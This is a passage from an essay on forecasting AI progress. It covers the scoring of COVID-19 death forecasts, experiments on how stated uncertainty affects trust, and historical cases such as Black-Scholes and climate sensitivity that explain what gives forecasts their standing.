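A team that gave 25 to 75 would score 50, which is better. But if 50 people had died, the wide interval would still score 50 and the narrow one only 20. Widening the intervals, as IHME did in April, therefore worsens the score when the narrower ones would have contained the outcome. The Hub combined the scores for 11 intervals with the error of the median. As with the Brier score, a team does best on average by reporting what it believes.

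This score gives credit for near misses, which not everyone would want. Suppose one forecast of hospital patients centres on 60 and a second, narrower one on 80, and 190 patients arrive. Bracher and colleagues calculate that the second forecast does better on the interval-based score because it was closer. The first does better on another common score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. For a hospital preparing beds, the second forecast would have been more useful.

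### How the models did

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. One was a simple baseline whose central prediction was that each state would have as many deaths as in the week before. Only 18 of the models beat it.

An ensemble that combined the teams' forecasts performed best overall. From July 2020, it used the median of their values at each quantile. Its error was 39 percent lower than the baseline's, and its 95 percent intervals contained the outcome 90 percent of the time. It was rarely the best for a particular state and week, but it ranked in the top half more than 75 percent of the time. A later IHME model, built differently from the first, had 21 percent less error than the baseline, but its 95 percent intervals contained only 59 percent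 of outcomes.

Accuracy fell quickly with lead time. Errors were about 76 percent larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. For the two teams that consistently forecast 20 weeks ahead, errors at that range were about three to four times as large as at one week. The baseline got worse even faster, so 19 models beat it at four weeks, compared with 11 at one week. Models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, so they were least reliable around turning points, when officials most needed them.

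Many of the paper's authors built models it scored, and the Hub's organisers ran the winning ensemble. This conflict of interest is less of a problem than usual because the teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known, and anyone can download the forecasts and repeat the scoring.

### What forecasters of AI could copy

Weather services had been scoring their forecasts for decades, but the Hub set up a similar system for a new disease within months. Its rules differ in several ways from common practice in forecasting AI milestones.

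| | Forecast Hub | Forecasts of AI milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Reported deaths, the same for every team | AGI, transformative AI or a superhuman coder, with varying definitions |
| Deadline | A fixed week | Often none, because the date is what they predict |
| Source for the answer | Johns Hopkins University's count, named in advance | Often the forecaster's own judgment |
| Uncertainty | 23 quantiles | A median, a range or a chart |
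| Baseline | Same as last week | Rarely any |

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year nearly met the Hub's standard. It had a deadline, a named source and a 60 percent interval, which is enough to calculate an interval score. But METR's measurements are unreliable across most of the range she predicted, so there may be no trustworthy measurement to score it against.

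An AI version of the Hub could ask every team the same 20 questions each quarter, such as what the best score on a named benchmark or a company's revenue will be in three, six and twelve months. The baseline could be last year's trend. Teams wouldn't need a forecasting model, since *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* applies the same score to predictions people made by judgment.

Such a hub would take much longer to identify good forecasters. The COVID-19 Hub covered 50 states for 79 weeks, which gave it almost 4,000 outcomes at each lead time. Twenty quarterly questions would give 80 outcomes a year, and many of those would change together whenever a company released a much stronger system.

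AI forecasts would also be more likely than short-range COVID-19 forecasts to change the outcomes they predict. Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks are already infected, so a two-week forecast has little time to affect the number of deaths. A one-year forecast of rapid AI progress could help persuade companies or governments to slow down. Teams could therefore submit one forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown and another that assumes specified limits. Graders could score the forecast whose condition came true, but the other would be as hard to check as the projection of 510,000 deaths.

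## What happens to uncertainty on its way to the reader

Most people who hear a forecast get a single number, even when the forecaster published a range. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub required 23 quantiles for every prediction, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under two hours to over 20. Newspapers reduced AI 2027's spread of dates to a single year. Forecasters often leave out the range themselves because they expect readers to trust them less if they express uncertainty. Experiments suggest that this fear is mostly unjustified, as long as the forecaster states the uncertainty in numbers.

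### Ranges and vague hedges

The best evidence on how stating uncertainty affects readers' trust comes from four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

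Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. If trust follows a bell curve, a reader with average trust would drop to about the 44th percentile after seeing the range and to about the 29th after seeing the sentence. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number (0.03 standard deviations), while the sentence lowered it by 0.21.

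In the third experiment, the effect on trust also depended on the format of the range. A range on its own reduced trust, as did "±99,000", but a range next to a central estimate did not significantly reduce it. The word "estimated", which journalists often use as a hedge, didn't reduce trust, but it also didn't make readers think the number was less certain.

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around a number, readers thought the number was about equally uncertain. To a reader with nothing to compare either range to, a forecaster who gives a two-year range for AGI may therefore seem about as sure as one who gives a 30-year range.

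The team also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the 3.9 percent rate noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as readers who saw no range.

All of these numbers described the past or present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues also tested a projection, which is closer to a capability forecast, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). In May 2020 they told people in the UK that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 didn't significantly change trust in the number or its source. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered trust in the number but not in the source. This experiment and a matching one on current deaths had 2,309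 participants in total.

In a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a hospitalisation rate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in the source. Kerr and colleagues never found that stating uncertainty increased trust. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally. So a range probably lowers trust slightly, and forecasters shouldn't expect readers to trust them more for including one.

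### Unsure advice and unsure advisers

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people made a forecast after getting advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, one exception was that people disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably".

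The same researchers later tested whether people followed the advice (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*). They ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, who earned money for accurate predictions. In one version, participants guessed the total points in an American football game and then learned that a statistical model predicted 45. Half of them also learned that the model gave a 75 percent chance of a total between 30 and 60. In the sports studies, people chose the model's forecast over their own about 3 percentage points more often when it came with an interval. The difference was in the same direction in all but one of the 12 studies, though it was not always statistically significant.

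Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring authority in the sense of reliance, and it suggests that giving an interval slightly increases reliance. But the participants were choosing between a model's prediction and their own guess about a game, whereas a minister may be choosing between a forecaster who gives a range and a rival who gives an exact date.

A precise forecast may have an advantage over a vaguer one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer. In one, people judged someone who answered a geography question with "20.85 miles" to be more confident than someone who answered "21 miles". In the other, players in a price-guessing game preferred help from audience members who had suggested prices like $63 over those who had suggested prices like $60. The extra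 precision was not evidence of knowledge. A forecast of "February 2027" may similarly sound better informed than "early 2027", even if both come from the same simulation.

According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who score low on a test of reflective thinking take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tend to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation is predictable. Forecasters who write for specialists may therefore benefit from stating doubts that would put off part of a wider audience.

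### Trust after a run of bad forecasts

One argument for giving probabilities is that they should protect a forecaster's reputation when the central estimate turns out wrong. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested this with a game about icy roads. On each of 120 virtual nights, students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the roads froze. Salting pays off when the chance of freezing is above

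1,000 / 6,000 ≈ 17 percent

A student playing the game can't tell from a forecast of 35°F whether the night will drop below freezing. Some students saw only the forecast temperature, while others also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. Another group saw the temperature and a recommendation on whether to salt, but no probability. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F for half the game and 6.5°F for the other half.

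Among the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first, those given probabilities made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.58 with percentages, 2.82 with days out of 100 and 2.14 with the temperature alone. The recommendation did no better than the temperature alone, although it always identified the choice with the better odds.

When the forecasts got worse, the students given probabilities still made better decisions than those given only the temperature, and the quality of their decisions fell less. With the temperature alone, decisions went from costing $140 a night more than the best policy to costing $521 more. With probabilities, the extra cost rose from $91 to $355. But trust fell by about as much in every group.

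The other 134 students saw the bad forecasts first, and for them the benefit of probabilities disappeared. They also gave the later, more accurate forecasts an average trust rating of 2.36, compared with 2.86 from students who had seen those forecasts first. Students playing a game for a few dollars are in a very different position from a government planning for AGI, but the result suggests that stating a probability may not protect a forecaster's credibility after a prominent early date passes.

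### How readers interpret "very likely"

According to *Verbal probabilities*, many organisations state probabilities in words, partly to avoid false precision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, uses a table that defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent, "likely" as above 66, "unlikely" as below 33 and "very unlikely" as below 10.

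Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent. Only 3 percent of the people who didn't see the IPCC's table of definitions gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90 percent, compared with 6 percent of those who could open the table at any time.

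A larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Putting the numbers next to the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

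Words can also make a forecast sound less certain than it is. Readers will underestimate a 95 percent probability if the forecaster calls it "very likely", and they will probably overestimate a 3 percent risk of catastrophe if the forecaster calls it "very unlikely".

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommended always printing a numerical range beside each probability term and changing the definitions to match how people use the words. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, one IPCC author had already rejected criticism of the current wording because policymakers from 195 countries had seen it and none had seriously objected. That is weak evidence that they understood it, since a reader who mistakenly takes "very likely" to mean 70 percent has no reason to object.

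The same word can also have several official meanings. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66 to 100 percent for the IPCC and 60 to 90 percent for NATO. An official who reads reports from both would need to remember which range applies.

### Why producers give one number

Many forecasters leave out ranges, even though including them reduces trust so little. The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. One of his examples is a 2010 estimate by the US Congressional Budget Office that a health-care law would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave a single figure, although nobody could know how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond.

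Manski argues that stronger assumptions produce sharper conclusions but make those conclusions less credible. The people who commission the analysis often reward sharpness. Manski repeats a story in which an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Analysts also need a single number when they fill in a budget spreadsheet, because it has one cell for each year's costs.

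Officials may also worry that uncertainty will delay decisions. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes an experiment in which students considered a hypothetical scenario about booking a holiday. Those who didn't yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew, and some would pay to postpone the choice. Waiting made sense because they were going to get the result. AGI forecasters can't promise an answer by a certain date, so officials who wait for one could wait a very long time.

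For *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2020), computer scientist Jessica Hullman surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 influential designers. Most thought showing uncertainty was valuable, but leaving it out was the norm. They worried about confusing readers or making the data look questionable, and some didn't know how to calculate the uncertainty. Hullman also suggests that a chart without error bars implies its author has checked that the pattern is real. Error bars give readers the means to disagree, so even authors with nothing to hide have a reason to leave them out.

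Each person who repeats a forecast then makes a similar choice about whether to keep the range, so the range can disappear without anyone being dishonest. If each person keeps it 70 percent of the time, only about 24 percent of versions (0.7⁴) still have it after four retellings. A writer who sees only a version without the range can't restore it.

Uncertainty can get lost even in an article meant to correct misreadings of METR's chart. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks people "are reading too much into the graph". But the article's opening says that Anthropic's latest system could complete tasks that take people more than 14 hours, without mentioning that this meant a 50 percent success rate or that the time estimate had a very wide interval around it.

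Forecasters have some control over whether their uncertainty reaches readers. In a review of research on scientific uncertainty, Gustafson and Rice report that caveats in press releases lead to more caveats in the resulting news stories. An uncertainty range in the press release is therefore more useful to news readers than a better one that appears only in an appendix.

### The certainty trough

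The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed another reason why doubt disappears. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he drew a curve he called the "certainty trough", which plots people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the work of producing it. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the technology, because they know its flaws. It is lowest among people who are committed to the programme but depend on others' results, such as managers and military users. It is high again among people who are alienated from the programme or favour a rival technology.

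MacKenzie based this on documents and interviews with people who had designed, managed or criticised the missiles. One dispute was about whether test results would hold in a war. The US Air Force fired its test missiles from California to the Marshall Islands, but wartime missiles would have flown over the Arctic, where no one had tested them. Critics, including supporters of bombers, argued that unknown errors on the new path could make the missiles miss. Guidance engineers could discuss such errors in detail, while many people who planned around the missiles simply used the official accuracy figure.

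The curve summarises these interviews rather than measured data, and MacKenzie gave it no numerical scale. Later research supports it only partly. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen found that climate modellers in the United States were not always the most aware of their models' weaknesses. Some had become attached to their models and at times talked about simulated results as if they were observations. Meteorologists who knew the atmosphere from measurements but didn't build the models could be more critical.

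AI forecasts also fit the trough unevenly. Thomas Kwa published a list of the time horizon's limitations because he thought others were overstating its precision, and Ajeya Cotra asked people not to share her key graphics. Both fit MacKenzie's claim that producers doubt their results more than users do. But DeepMind's researchers published intervals for the Chinchilla exponents that were far too narrow, and outsiders had to correct them. The trough is a good explanation of why users can be too confident, but it doesn't guarantee that producers' stated uncertainty is wide enough.

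Researchers could test MacKenzie's idea by asking modellers, policy staff and critics to give an 80 percent interval for the same benchmark score a year ahead. If he is right, the policy staff will give the narrowest intervals. Comparing the intervals with the actual results would also show whose were too narrow, which his interviews couldn't do.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

From 1996, the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a fan chart so that readers would see the range, with shaded bands spreading out from the latest data. In more recent versions, the darkest band covers the central 30 percent of the probability and the whole fan covers 90 percent. If the fan is well calibrated, inflation should fall outside it about one time in ten.

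This was an unusually honest way to present an official forecast, and it let outsiders check the Bank's calibration over many quarters. But readers who want to know how likely inflation is to exceed 4 percent, for example, have to estimate it from the shaded bands, and it is easier to just follow the middle of the fan.

After inflation rose far above the Bank's forecasts in 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his 2024 report, he recommended dropping the fan charts. He found that they had a weak conceptual basis, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and attracted little public attention. He suggested describing the main risks in words and publishing alternative scenarios, such as what would happen to inflation and interest rates if energy prices rose.

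Scenarios can show why the forecast might be wrong and how the Bank would respond, which a fan chart can't. But the experiments on trust and on the IPCC's terms are a reason to keep numbers beside the words. Readers can also mistake a scenario without probabilities for the prediction, as many did with AI 2027, which described one of many scenarios its authors considered possible.

### Modes, medians and ranges

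AI timeline forecasts are harder to summarise than inflation forecasts because their distribution is lopsided. AGI can't arrive before today, but it could arrive decades from now or never. The table shows an invented forecast, made at the start of 2027.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 12% | 20% |
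| 2029 | 10% | 30% |
| 2030 | 8% | 38% |
| 2031 | 7% | 45% |
| 2032 | 6% | 51% |
| 2033–2040 | 24% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

The forecast's mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. Its median, the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent, is 2032. The central 80 percent of the distribution runs from 2028 to 2060, and if part of the 10 percent after 2060 stands for "never", the forecast has no average date. A journalist could truthfully report the mode, the median or the range, and readers would get very different impressions. The mode is the most misleading, as the title "AI 2027" showed.

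The median also moves later as years pass without AGI, which can look like a retreat. Suppose 2032 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. Of the original 100 percentage points, 49 are left. The new median is the year by which half of those are used up, at 51 + 24.5 = 75.5, which the last column reaches in 2041. The median has moved nine years later although the forecaster still believes everything in the original table. Assuming the chances are spread evenly within each period, anyone could have calculated this shift in 2027.

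Some people who write about AI timelines suggest telling policymakers that experts can't rule out an early date and think a somewhat later one is more likely than not. This is better than a single year because it gives two points on the distribution. But "can't rule out" fits a 1 percent chance as well as a 30 percent chance, and those may call for very different policies. Using the numbers in the table, a forecaster could instead write:

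"There is about a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and a 50 percent chance by 2032, but a 25 percent chance that it takes until after 2040 or never happens."

The sentence includes a central estimate and both tails, and it would fit in a press release. The forecaster would still have to define AGI and explain how much of the distribution is based on judgment. None of the experiments described here tested a sentence like this, or any other AI forecast, so its advantage over a single date is inferred from research on other subjects.

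People disagree about which date forecasters should emphasise. Some argue that forecasters should warn about early dates even if they are unlikely, because a government that needs four years to build a testing institute can't wait for the median date. Others worry that the public will remember only the early date and dismiss the next warning once that date passes. LeClerc's results give this worry some support, because bad forecasts lowered trust in better ones that came later. But unlikely early dates do matter most for preparations that take a long time. A forecaster can address both concerns by giving the probability in the same sentence as the early date and keeping the date out of the title.

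## What gave these forecasts their standing

The table compares six forecasts about AI and three older models by how people made them, what tests they had passed, who used them, what happened to their uncertainty, and how they performed later.

| Forecast | Method | Tests passed at publication | Who used it | What became of the uncertainty | How it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 percent of US jobs (2013) | Classifier trained on 70 hand-made labels | Agreement with its own labels | White House, World Bank, Bank of England | "Could" became "will" | Scores explained about 2 percent of the variation in job growth |
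| Scaling laws (2020) | Curves fitted to small training runs | Fit to past data | OpenAI and other developers | Developers trusted the weak rule on model size along with the strong curve | Predicted GPT-4's loss closely, but the size rule was wrong |
| Biological anchors (2020) | Simulation based on brains and evolution | None | Open Philanthropy, other forecasters | A wide range became "2050" | Badly underestimated algorithmic progress |
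| METR's time horizons (2025) | Line fitted to timed tasks | Fit to past data | Official reports, press, other forecasters | Many readers never saw the intervals | Right about exponential growth, but too slow |
| AI 2027 (2025) | Simulations and judgment | None | A large public, some people choosing careers | Readers took the story's year as the prediction | 2025 went at about two-thirds to three-quarters of its pace |
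| Compute thresholds (2023–2025) | A round number of operations | None | US government, EU, California | The laws never gave a range | 10²⁶ missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models |
| Computer weather forecasts (1950) | Equations of physics | Four hindcasts with mixed scores | Three US agencies | Forecasters published scores, and later probabilities | Improved for 70 years |
| World3 (1972) | Simulation of stocks and flows | No out-of-sample test | Politicians, press, the public | Readers took dates from graphs without scales | Main prediction still unsettled |
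| Report 9 on COVID-19 (2020) | Simulation of infections | No test on COVID-19 deaths | British government | A range became 510,000 | Nobody can check the main scenario |

None of the six AI forecasts had passed an out-of-sample test of its main claim when people started to rely on it. Nobody could measure the forecasts' accuracy yet, so it can't have been the reason their first users relied on them.

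The table includes only famous forecasts, so it is hard to establish what gave them their standing. A single memorable number, for example, can't explain a forecast's fame if most forgotten forecasts also gave one. Nobody has collected a comparable sample of forgotten forecasts, so the best evidence comes from differences among the famous ones and from historical studies of other fields.

### Familiar units

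People can picture a job, a death or an hour of work. METR's results come close to a natural experiment on whether being easy to picture matters. Nguyen and Fithian's general ability score tracked METR's published horizons almost perfectly, but journalists quote METR's hours rather than the score. METR published the hours more than a year earlier, so some of their advantage may come from being first.

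A forecast can gain authority without using a familiar unit. Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento wrote rules in terms of floating-point operations, which few voters could picture, and developers made very expensive decisions based on pretraining loss. A familiar unit probably helps a forecast spread among the public but matters much less to specialists who have to apply it.

### Moore's law

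A forecast may also gain authority by looking like a law of nature. "Scaling laws" are an example, and journalists have compared METR's trend to Moore's law. In 1965, Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and forecast that this would continue. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the Semiconductor Industry Association used this observation as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. A company designing a chip to sell in four years needs to know how small its transistors will be by then, and so does the company building the machines to make them. If both plan for two doublings, the machines will be ready when the design is. A chipmaker that plans for only one doubling will have half as many transistors per chip as its rivals. Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling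 prophecy".

Moore's law therefore had a good record partly because people trusted it, though engineers still had to solve a new physical problem at every step. Reflexivity worked in the opposite direction for Report 9, whose readers acted to prevent what it described. Nobody took Report 9 or AI 2027 for laws, so a law-like form can't explain their standing.

### The Black-Scholes formula

Historians of finance have studied a case in which a model fitted the world better as people used it, and then worse. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, with important help from Robert Merton. The only input that a trader can't simply look up is volatility, which measures how much the share price tends to move in a year. For an option to buy at today's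 share price, and ignoring interest, the formula comes to roughly

option price ≈ 0.4 × share price × volatility × √(years left)

With a $100 share, a volatility of 20 percent and three months left, this gives 0.4 × 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = $4.

MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* describes how the trader Mathew Gladstein had the formula's prices ready when the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973. Actual prices were 30 to 40 percent higher, and he phoned Scholes to say, "Your model is a joke." In the example, the option would have sold for $5.20 to $5.60. Running the formula backwards from those prices gives a volatility of 26 to 28 percent, called the implied volatility. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same end date should have the same implied volatility, and checking this became the formula's most important test.

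Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices and told them how to use the sheets to find options on the same share with different implied volatilities. If one option had an implied volatility of 25 percent and another had 35, a trader would buy the first and sell the second. This raised the price of the first and lowered the price of the second, so the gap shrank. By the late 1970s, according to MacKenzie's *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003), the remaining differences were too small to matter economically.

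The market's rules also moved closer to the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that traders can borrow freely to buy shares, which US rules prevented. Regulators then let professional options dealers borrow the full cost of their shares, as long as they held about the number the formula gave. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) concluded that the theory succeeded because markets changed and traders used it, rather than because it described an existing pattern.

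On 19 October 1987, futures on the S&P 500 share index fell 29 percent in a day. Under the formula's assumptions, the probability of such a fall was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Some of the selling came from funds that used the same theory to limit their losses, because their method required them to sell more as prices fell. Options on the same share have had different implied volatilities ever since.

This later failure is good evidence against the simplest objection, that the formula was always right and traders just took a while to learn it. It doesn't prove that traders caused the earlier fit, because the formula and the exchange appeared in the same year, and MacKenzie and Bamford accept that nobody can fully separate their effects on prices. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, argues that the model mostly refined what traders were already doing, and that the new exchanges directly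 caused the growth in trading.

People can also make a model fail by exploiting it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies let banks download the software that rated bundles of loans, so banks could search for the highest-paying bundle that still got a good rating. That bundle was usually the riskiest. Default rates on some of these securities were about a hundred times the rate one agency had assumed.

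AI companies can also make a forecast of a benchmark score come true without the improvement in ability that readers care about. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. Similarly, a developer could stay below a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations by planning a training run of 9 × 10²⁵.

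### Reputation and openness

Black, Scholes and Merton were young economists with little authority, and the journal that eventually published their option-pricing formula had first rejected it as too specialised. Traders adopted the formula because it made them money, so a forecast doesn't need famous authors if its users can quickly see that it works.

Readers can't yet check an AGI forecast against the outcome, so they have more reason to consider who wrote it. Kokotajlo's earlier predictions gave AI 2027 credibility, and Open Philanthropy's money made people pay attention to Cotra's report. Forecasters use reputation too. Hadshar reports that teams in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) argued for expecting advanced AI early partly because other forecasts had moved earlier, and because people who had thought about the question for a long time tended to give earlier dates.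 These are reasonable clues, but a forecast that uses them partly repeats older forecasts.

Forecasts may gain authority from being open to testing, even when they do badly on the tests. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, writes that finance theory gained credibility from being testable, although the results were mixed. The AI Futures Project may have gained credibility in the same way when it published its code and paid people who found mistakes.

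Forecasts can gain standing without being open to outside scrutiny. Report 9 and *The Limits to Growth* became influential before outsiders could examine the code or the full documentation, and METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic was enough for the AI Futures Project to change its dates. Stating a forecast's limits doesn't seem to reduce its standing much either. Frey and Osborne's paper and Cotra's draft became reference points despite their clear warnings.

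### Few rivals, and a range that stayed put

A forecast can become the default because there is hardly anything else to cite. Sarma and colleagues note that few people build compute-based models of AGI, and that other researchers have put little effort into extending them or developing alternatives. This probably helped biological anchors, but it doesn't explain why the 47 percent estimate remained so popular after other researchers published estimates of 9 and 14 percent. Being first may matter more than having no competitors, because later forecasters have to explain why their number differs from the well-known one.

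Climate science has a well-studied example of an estimate that became hard to change. Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a panel led by Jule Charney, who had also led the first computer weather forecasts, estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Nearly 40 years later the best estimate was largely the same, according to Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*.

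*Anchoring devices in science for policy*, a 1998 paper by van der Sluijs and colleagues, traces the history of this range, and Lahn summarises its findings in *Boundary Objects*. Modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each one and seeing how much it warmed. When they had to explain the results to policymakers, they used the same range as shorthand for how much warming to expect. In 1995 the chair of the IPCC presented it to governments as one of the main findings of climate science. People now treated it as a property of the real climate, which gave scientists a new reason to measure it more exactly.

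The range had stayed the same while its meaning and the evidence behind it changed. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Carbon Brief that the 1979 panel had understated its uncertainty. If he is right, the same range was much better supported decades later, even though the unchanged numbers can look like a lack of progress. The IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) warns that once such an estimate anchors policymakers' expectations to a number, they may neglect extreme possibilities that the consensus left out. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how policymakers think.

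The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is another number that stayed in use after its original basis was gone. California adopted it after President Trump had revoked the executive order it came from, and after better algorithms had changed what developers could build with that much compute.

### Institutions that need a number

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argues that officials turn to rules of calculation when outsiders don't trust their judgment. In *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust* (2007), he traces modern cost-benefit analysis to agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers, where engineers practised it before economists got involved. An engineer who recommends a dam on judgment alone can be accused of doing a politician a favour, but that accusation is harder to make if every dam has to pass the same calculation.

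In Florin and Porter's *The Greatest Number*, an interview, Porter says that quantitative methods grew up inside many kinds of institutions, and he rejects the idea that these officials were just copying science for its prestige. His 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* compares professions that faced different amounts of pressure. British actuaries in the 19th century managed to keep relying on their own judgment, while American accountants in the 20th century had to accept explicit rules. *In Numbers We Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, draws a similar contrast between Britain's closed, informal style of regulation and the open, quantitative and adversarial American one.

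Of the AI forecasts, the compute thresholds fit Porter's theory best. A regulator who decided case by case which systems were dangerous would face constant accusations of bias, whereas a developer can calculate for itself whether it has crossed 10²⁶ operations. But the theory explains only why lawmakers wanted a number, not why they chose 10²⁶, since the European Union had the same need and chose a threshold ten times lower.

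A fixed rule doesn't keep politics out either. The Corps required a project's benefits to exceed its costs, but Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) notes that people fought over what to count and that the assessments changed with political pressure. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and prevents $90 million of flood damage, so it fails. If someone also counts $15 million in benefits from boating and fishing on the new lake, the total rises to $105 million and the dam passes.

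Porter relies on detailed histories, which are good evidence of how particular agencies came to depend on calculation. They are less useful for understanding forecasts like AI 2027, which became famous even though no agency needed the date it predicted.

### Outcomes too distant to check

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced the study of expectations about technology. Sociologists in this field think a promising forecast has its greatest effect before anyone can test it. *Promises, promises, promises* (Making Science Public, 2017) quotes van Lente and colleagues, who call expectations "performative" because they attract the allies a project needs. Someone describes a future technology, investors and researchers join, and their money and work make that future more likely.

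*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that expectations matter most for technologies that haven't yet shown any practical value, because investors have nothing else to go on. AGI fits this description. Researchers in the Expectations Network, founded in 2002, also found that early hype about new fields often far exceeded the results.

A technology can attract allies and still fall short of forecasts. The XPT asked its forecasters about two climate technologies that many governments were counting on. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...*, the typical expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the typical superforecaster expected 0.32 million. They removed 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median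 forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50.

A distant date protects a forecast from being proved wrong, but it can't by itself make the forecast famous, since most predictions about 2050 get no attention. The METR trend gained followers while new measurements kept coming in. IHME's COVID-19 model was influential in the same weeks that its daily forecasts were failing, which suggests that users may not check a forecast even when they can.

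### Whether standing tracked accuracy

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known, so the organisers could compare the forecasts of two groups with different claims to authority. Superforecasters had strong records on other subjects, and domain experts knew the field. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
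|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the errors were not fully independent. Still, anyone who trusted the superforecasters about AI because of their record in geopolitics would have been misled.

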